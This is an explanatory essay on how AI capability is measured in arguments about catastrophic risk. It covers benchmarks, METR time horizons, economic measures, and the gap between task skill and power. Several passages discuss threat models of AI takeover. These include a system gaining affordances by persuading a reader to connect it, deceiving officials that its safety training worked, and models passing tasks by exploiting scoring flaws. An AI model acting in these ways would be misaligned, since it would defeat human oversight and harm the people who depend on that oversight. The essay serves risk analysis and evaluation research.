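# Measuring AI capability in arguments about risk: task skill, economic output, physical control and power over outcomes

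## What "capability" means in arguments about AI risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's capability is what it can do. Arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe usually rest on the claim that systems will become "capable enough" to cause one. But people measure capability in several ways, and the same system can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a program that passes every examination may earn no money or be unable to run a warehouse.

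### The basic argument and its ambiguous term

In its simplest form the argument for catastrophic risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers will build highly capable AI systems.
2. Highly capable AI systems could overpower humanity.
3. Some of those systems would have reason to do so.
4. Therefore AI systems may overpower humanity.

"Overpower" can refer to several outcomes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude the milder case in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Whichever outcome is meant, the conclusion follows only if "capable" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2.

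Support for premise 1 usually comes from tests. Successive AI models have scored higher on examinations, programming problems and scientific questions, and this trend seems likely to continue as developers add computing power and data. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators choose an ability, such as mathematical or legal reasoning, set the system tasks that require it, and score the output. The paper classifies studies of what happens once people use a system in the real world as impact evaluations rather than capability evaluations.

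Premise 2 requires an ability that these tests do not measure. To overpower humanity, a system would have to prevail against people who resist it and who start with control of the electricity, the money and the armies. Someone who supports premise 1 with test scores, and then reads "highly capable" in premise 2 as "able to prevail over people", equivocates by using the term in two senses, so the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true.

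Using "capable" in only one sense fixes the logic but leaves one premise hard to support. If the word means skill at tasks, premise 1 has strong evidence, but premise 2 becomes the large empirical claim that skill at tasks brings power. If it means power, premise 2 is close to a truism, but anyone who asserts premise 1 has to show that developers will build systems that have power, and test scores are at best indirect evidence of that.

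Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean having the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so their premises are about power rather than skill at tasks. Their case that no scientific barrier will halt progress rests partly on the talent and money going into AI and on the recent improvement in AI systems, which is mostly improvement at tasks. That improvement does not by itself establish power in their sense, but they give further reasons, among them that AI could speed up its own development and that systems of roughly human intelligence might already be dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds the link between task skill and power into his definition, counting a system as advanced only if it excels at tasks that confer significant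 power.

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) divides the argument into six premises. One is that people can build goal-directed systems smarter than humans, another is that such systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals, and a later one is that stopping them from gaining power would be extraordinarily difficult. A reader can therefore accept the premise about intelligence and reject the one about effectiveness, which the short argument does not allow. Levinstein and Rushing say the argument was inspired by an observation about evolution, that intelligence is the main reason humans have so much control over other animals and the earth. They are less sure about motive, and give a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

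In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject the idea that more capable AI simply means greater danger. For a system acting on its own, they treat capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and the weakness of existing safeguards as separate conditions. They argue that exceptional performance on a cognitive task is not evidence for the whole chain of events that leads to extinction. They do not present the conditions as a universal checklist, because people can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

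Many writers once used "intelligence" where the premises above use "capable", and some still do. Researchers who favour the newer word point out that people associate intelligence with consciousness and humanlike feeling, neither of which a dangerous system would need. Critics often dismiss an impressive result by saying that it shows no real understanding, which shifts the discussion away from what the system can do. "Intelligence" also suggests mathematics more readily than politics, although skill at manipulation and deception may matter more for overpowering people. Other researchers want to keep phrases like "cognitive ability", because such phrases help explain why planning, persuasion and research skill tend to arrive together, and because "capability" also covers things like the strength of a robot arm, which is not the source of the worry.

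Using the word "capability" avoids a distracting dispute about minds, but it leaves open which sense of "capable" is meant. Two common definitions of general AI use different senses. One covers systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, so it concerns kinds of work. The other, from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If those environments include rivals and governments, the second definition comes close to a definition of power.

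### A definition of capability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a philosophy paper by Harding and Sharadin, proposes a more exact definition: a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". To apply this definition, evaluators first define the task by choosing a set of problems and a rule for success on each. They then look for some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt or the method of sampling the model's output, under which an output reliably succeeds across the problems if it is best explained as an attempt at the task.

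Evaluators can check whether a model "tried" to do a task from its behavior, and the word does not imply that the model has a mind. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the user has instead told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so it does not count as an attempt at addition. Evaluators discard such outputs before they count successes.

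A high benchmark score can be poor evidence of the capability the benchmark is named after. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which those rules give the wrong answer. GPT-4 scored well on a well-known set of problems about cause and effect, but it had memorised most of them.

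Low scores can also mislead, because performance under particular circumstances may not reveal competence, the underlying ability. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail in a badly lit room without losing the skill. Language models' performance is very sensitive to circumstances. Harding and Sharadin note that adding worked examples to a prompt, or having the model reason step by step, improves results on many tasks without changing the model. A safety evaluator who stops at the first failure may therefore miss a capability that a more skilful user would find.

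For arguments about risk, the definition is limited because it leaves open what counts as a task. Adding two numbers is a task, and so is winning a war. The definition also counts a capability as present if *some* set of background conditions brings it out. This matters little for arithmetic, where the conditions are prompts and settings. But for seizing control of a country, a generous set of conditions might include an army, and then even a modest system would qualify. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a generic ability from one specific to a deployment, where evaluators hold fixed the conditions the model will actually meet. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its generic ability to write harmful text but lacks that ability as deployed.

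### Capabilities and affordances

Auditors need a name for what the surroundings contribute. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, call a system's resources and opportunities for influencing the world its affordances. Internet access is one; money and permission to run code are others. With this term they distinguish three sets of capabilities:

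- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot that sits in cold storage, with nobody running it, still has them.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no connection cannot browse in this sense.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances that it could go on to obtain. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with web access it could find a calculator.

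Giving a system more affordances enlarges the other two sets but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. The argument equivocates between absolute and reachable capabilities. Test scores are mainly evidence about absolute capabilities, since evaluators supply whatever the test requires. Premise 2 is about whether a system could overpower people starting from its actual situation, perhaps by first acquiring what it lacks, which is a claim about reachable capabilities.

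Regulators have adopted a similar division. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act (in *AI Act Documents*) lists the ability to control physical systems as a capability, and access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, as an affordance. A separate list covers propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, which are relevant to premise 3.

### Kinds of measure, and what a risk argument demands of them

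Writers on AI risk define "capable" by four kinds of measure. The first, task skill, is how well a system performs defined tasks. Evaluators report it as a benchmark score or a time horizon. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a skilled human, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

Economic measures of capability include growth, revenue and the share of paid work that AI can do. They depend on the quality of the AI's answers and on whatever else a useful product needs, including a low enough cost and customers' trust.

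Physical control is the ability to design, build, run and repair machines, energy systems and factories. A system with enough of it could keep its own hardware going without human labour.

Power over outcomes is an AI system's ability, in its actual situation, to make the world turn out one way rather than another. Strategic advantage is this power relative to that of rivals, including humans who use AI.

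The four measures of capability have no common unit. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between AI and human control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand and restrain them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. Until someone defines both in the same terms, the formula is shorthand, and nobody can say whether the gap is large.

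A measure used to support a risk argument must have validity, the degree to which it tracks the property the argument is about. Harding and Sharadin stress one part of validity, which is how closely the test resembles the setting in which people will use the model. The European code requires signatories to run evaluations with external validity, so that results hold beyond the test. Much of the present evidence is weak on this point. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that grades evaluations by their validity, found only weak plausibility for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. It attributed this result to the immaturity of evaluation science and warned against reading it as a sign of low risk.

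The measure also needs headroom, which is the ability to distinguish a strong system from a stronger one. Once several models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer separate them, although *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the test transcripts still contain signs of which model is more capable. A lack of headroom is a serious defect because catastrophe arguments are mostly about systems stronger than today's. Some abilities may never have a good benchmark. Harding and Sharadin give the example of scientific discovery, where most humans lack the ability and nobody can write down the right answers in advance.

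Finally, people must be able to take the measurement before the harm occurs. A system that had overpowered humanity would have proved that it could, but too late for anyone to act on the proof. Policymakers need a dangerous threshold, a level on some measure at which a system counts as posing a catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such thresholds are hard to assess, and that even if people agree on where they lie, capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to detect when a system has crossed one.

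This last demand tends to conflict with validity. Developers can obtain and use benchmark scores before they release a model. Under the European code, one condition for treating a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one is that it scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks. The code also requires, among other things, that developers foresee no materially different risk scenario. That judgement is closer to what premise 2 is about, but it is much harder to base on a test.

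### Two test cases

Two hypothetical systems show how far the measures can diverge. System A outperforms human experts on every examination but has no network access, money or tools. System B runs payments, logistics and factories, but its exam scores are middling.

A is far ahead of B in task skill, but B has more contextual capability because it could halt a region's deliveries this afternoon, while A can only produce answers for whoever reads them. If A could persuade a reader to connect it to a network, or give advice so valuable that people offered it tools in return, its reachable capabilities might be very large. They stay small if nobody acts on its answers, however high its scores. Levinstein and Rushing argue that the non-cognitive powers a system starts with affect which plans are open to it. They suggest that lacking a body and depending on electricity could make a takeover much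 more difficult, and that such a system might prefer to trade with humans.

System B already has the affordances, but only because its operators allow it to have them. They may be able to switch it off or replace it, and a system of middling skill may be poor at planning against them. This is only limited reassurance, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, fairly limited systems can create hard control problems when people deploy them widely or connect them to consequential decisions. B could also do great damage without trying to do anything. If a software fault froze the payments, wages would go unpaid, even though by Harding and Sharadin's definition the event would be no evidence that B has the capability to freeze them. Whether B could *overpower* anyone depends instead on whether it could keep its position when people tried to take it back.

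## Task skill: benchmark scores and time horizons

To make a benchmark score, evaluators give a model a set of tasks, mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, and average the marks. If a model attempts 100 problems four times each and passes 250 of the 400 attempts, it scores 62.5%. The evaluators also decide which tools the model may use, how long it may work and how much each problem counts. If 60 of the 100 problems are variants of one puzzle, a plain average mostly measures skill at that puzzle, so some evaluators give less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

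A higher score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another at whatever the benchmark tests. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. A rise from 40% to 50% may take only a slight improvement if many of the remaining problems are about equally hard, or a very large one if they are not.

Any fixed set of problems also has a maximum score, and models can reach it quickly. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose hardest problems make up Tier 4. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Even a much stronger successor could gain at most 2.4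 points.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

One way around the ceiling is to combine easy and hard benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item-response theory, a branch of statistics familiar from school testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form the theory assumes that

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty,

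where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has log-odds of 0, which is a 50% chance.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1 and a hard one has difficulty 3. A model of ability 2 would score about 73% on the first and 27% on the second, while a model of ability 4 would score 95% and 73%. The hard benchmark separates the two models by 46 points and the easy one by only 22. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores. Not every model has to take every test. If some models have taken both benchmarks, their results show how much harder one is than the other, and evaluators can then compare a model that took only the easy one with a model that took only the hard one.

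The resulting scale has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, so an ability of 14 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' abilities. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as a tradeoff for being able to combine so many benchmarks. They also ask whether one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well enough, which is a fair question for systems that are very good at some tasks and poor at others.

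### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives the scale a unit by tying difficulty to human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon for this purpose. The measurement has five steps:

1. Choose the tasks. The suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. A program scores the results.
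2. Time people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of 2 and 8 hours make it a 4-hour task. For 29% of the tasks METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's value instead.
3. Run the model. Staff connect it to software that lets it use tools, and it attempts each task six to eight times. Reviewers then check for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
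4. Fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

With the logarithm taken to base 2, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(h/t))),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

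For example, a model could have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 4-hour task is two halvings shorter, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the success rate is about 23%. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours.

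The slope matters a good deal. A second model has the same 50% horizon of 16 hours, but its slope is twice as steep.

| | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 92% | 99% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 77% | 92% |
| Success on 64-hour tasks | 23% | 8% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 99% horizon | 5 minutes | 1.1 hours |

Which column is more worrying depends on the danger. Someone who can easily retry a cyberattack needs only an occasional success, so they would do better on very long tasks with the first model. A system with only one chance to carry out a plan in secret would need the second model's reliability.

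METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It would also require almost all tasks to be scored correctly, because if the scoring were broken on 2% of tasks at every length, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

### What a horizon does and does not mean

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's running record of results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task does not make it longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

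The 50% success rate reflects both differences between tasks and chance variation between runs on the same task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running a model again after it fails therefore helps less than it would if every run had a 50% chance of success.

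METR compares AI with contractors who had never seen the project before, so it suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time.

Horizons also differ by field. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method works badly. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own attempt to apply it to video understanding, where the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed. Even for ordinary programming problems, a horizon is specific to the test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats horizons as compact summaries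 that depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks. An alternative curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, ranked the models much as METR's did and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### How the task suite ran out

METR found that from 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. Growth appears to have sped up, although by how much depends on the tasks and the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the suite of 228 tasks, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the older suite of 170. It puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used, because in a year the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

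Much of the difference between the suites came from revised estimates for the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to under 4 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The new suite was meant to measure longer time horizons. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. The revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and had estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR still called such intervals very wide.

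By early 2026, models were again close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In January the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, and that the benchmark was nearly saturated and could hardly distinguish between models at that level. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

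An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers more than three and a half doublings. At the doubling times METR has measured since 2023, that is more than a year of progress, so the measurement could not show whether Opus 4.6 was on the trend or far from it.

### The November update and tasks that need judgment

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT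 Technology Review. Models did worse on work that called for judgment.

In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

These results fit how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned a reward, so it works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. It is still uncertain how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check. An argument for catastrophic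 risk depends on the answer, because a plan to overpower people would offer few quick and clear signals of success.

Reports from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work with estimates derived from benchmarks. The estimates came from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons, because METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest models. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model from any company on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

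The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The conversion extends a relationship between two scales beyond the range where anyone has tested it. Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not released comparable data. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil, and these lower the measured success rate however skilled the model is. Still, a ratio of 33 is large, and METR's earlier research found a similar pattern. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole rather than with an automatic test.

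### How far the numbers can move

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems.

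Equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal progress. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked that they had not simply fitted noise by predicting results on families of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their central estimates were more accurate than the standard method's on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

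This affects the history of the trend more than its latest points, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its hours are not quite right. But the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours, and a second flat stretch there would make a jump from one week to one month much less impressive than it sounds.

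The choice of curve has a larger effect on the most recent models. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a research note that METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry changed the record so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

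Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR had also just corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent results, lowering them by up to 20%. The choice of tasks matters more, often shifting an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

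The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, so passing them overstates a model's time horizon. One method of correcting for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

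Another correction raises time horizons instead. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, and people who gave up or got the answer wrong might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

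The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that reanalysis. This makes sense, because if every task really takes half as long as METR recorded, every horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. An error that varies with task length could change the growth rate. If METR had assigned its strongest engineers to the hardest tasks, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that. The agreement between METR's two suites is also weaker support than it seems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks in common and concludes that the two data releases are not independent replications.

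The rate of growth is thus a safer premise for an argument about risk than any particular horizon. A policy that takes effect at a 40-hour horizon, for example, would depend on a number that analysts can easily change by a factor of two.

### What task skill says about System A

System A, the hypothetical system that outperforms experts on every examination but has no network access, money or tools, would do extremely well on the tests described here. Its examination scores would show that it is better than the experts, but not by how much. To measure its time horizon, METR would have to give it a computer and tools, so the result would describe A's absolute capabilities rather than what it can do in its current situation.

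Some scores are more relevant to A's situation than others. Doing well on cybersecurity tasks would suggest that A could gain access nobody had given it, while a perfect score in organic chemistry would not. But even cybersecurity tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. They do not test whether A could win over a cautious operator, or keep pursuing its plans for months while people tried to stop it.

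Low scores can be more informative than high ones. If a model with good tools, clear instructions and a skilled evaluator cannot finish a day's programming, it is unlikely to manage a far longer project in secret. Evaluators can also test this before release, on an isolated computer, without waiting for customers or rivals to react. None of the other measures of capability is as easy to take before deployment. A full time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, and most of the remaining time goes to fixing broken software and reviewing suspicious runs.

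This use of task skill fails when evaluators run short of tasks that are hard enough for the model, as happened with Claude Mythos 5. Before the model's release in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its capability. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not establish a bound. METR did see the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research problem, choose poorly which measures of success to pursue. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because the test scores were no longer enough to support that judgement, METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

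## Economic output: growth, automation and revenue

Economic measures of AI capability have no maximum score, and customers keep bringing new tasks, whereas benchmark designers run out of hard problems, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5. Forecasters have used economic measures for years to define when AI becomes "transformative" and how suddenly that would happen.

### Growth rates and the share of tasks

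The usual measure of a whole economy is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quotes two definitions based on GDP and argues against them.

The first is Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, and at 30% it would double in under three. Because the definition assumes this use, it depends on what the software could do, whether or not anyone has installed it, so nobody could tell from published growth figures alone whether the software meets the definition.

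Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth to define the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to overwhelming ones. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose output stands at 100 in 2030. If it reaches 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035, takeoff is slow, and four years of roughly 19% annual growth have given people warning. If it rises only to 113 by 2034 and then doubles in a single year, takeoff is fast.

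In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured AI capability mainly by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He chose this over growth rates because AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks delayed or muted the effect on GDP. A task counts as readily automatable when firms would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does the task.

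Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of tasks to when it can do all of them. World GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour, so 20% of the work is worth about $10 trillion a year. His median estimate for the length of takeoff is three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He believes that AI able to do 100% of tasks could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. Lower percentages have no such link to danger, and his model cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. Davidson also concedes that the percentage of tasks AI can do is hard to measure, and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks.

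### Samples of paid work

Since nobody can observe Davidson's share directly, several groups test AI on samples of paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of these benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks that professionals devised for 44 occupations, such as quoting a price for medical equipment or writing up an insurance investigation. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of the comparisons. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version on newer models, and Claude Opus 4.8 led it in June with a rating of 1890. That rating only compares models with one another, so it does not show how much more often they now match professionals.

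The Remote Labor Index is much harder. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, including product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the one the client bought. The best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. The newer models also used better software, including a second agent that criticised each draft.

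An economic measure has to include cost, which most benchmark scores leave out. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, whereas clients had paid the freelancers about $600 per project. The actual computing cost was lower because many attempts used less, but a client would also have to pay someone to check the results, since only about one in six was acceptable.

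On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were no harder for the models, so METR's time-horizon method does not work there. For example, AI still fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but it can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on these benchmarks, but they do not think a perfect score would mean AI could replace the workers. The tasks are self-contained, and the model cannot ask the client what they meant. Epoch AI tried to get closer to a real job by giving models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models earned 65% of the available marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra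 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, although two led Epoch's capability index.

Benchmark scores also depend on which work is sampled. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* against sampling tasks in proportion to GDP, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors. Their benchmark covers cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI research, among other fields, and the best model scores 12%. They chose those fields for their commercial value, but several also concern writers on catastrophic risk. An average over 44 occupations could rise a long way without any change in AI performance in those fields.

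### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters for planning is the point of no return, the time after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI.
2. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, but possibly of different capabilities, and each would follow after its own delay.
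3. In several plausible scenarios, the point of no return comes first.
4. Therefore GDP may still look normal when it is too late to act, and it is a poor guide to how much time is left.

The point of no return could come well before any visible takeover. It might be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, or a period of years in which people gradually lose influence.

An example with dates illustrates the second premise. Suppose AI becomes good enough to transform industry in 2029, but companies need five years to build factories and change working methods. In 2031, AI gains a different set of skills, good enough to win a political struggle, and these take one year to have their effect. The point of no return then comes in 2032 and growth picks up in 2034, even though the commercially useful skills came first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption,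 which would widen this gap.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why political effects might come before economic ones. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a single system costing a million dollars a day could direct a political faction from behind the scenes. Governments might also hoard their best AI instead of selling it. At first, a hostile system might only have to convince officials that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid.

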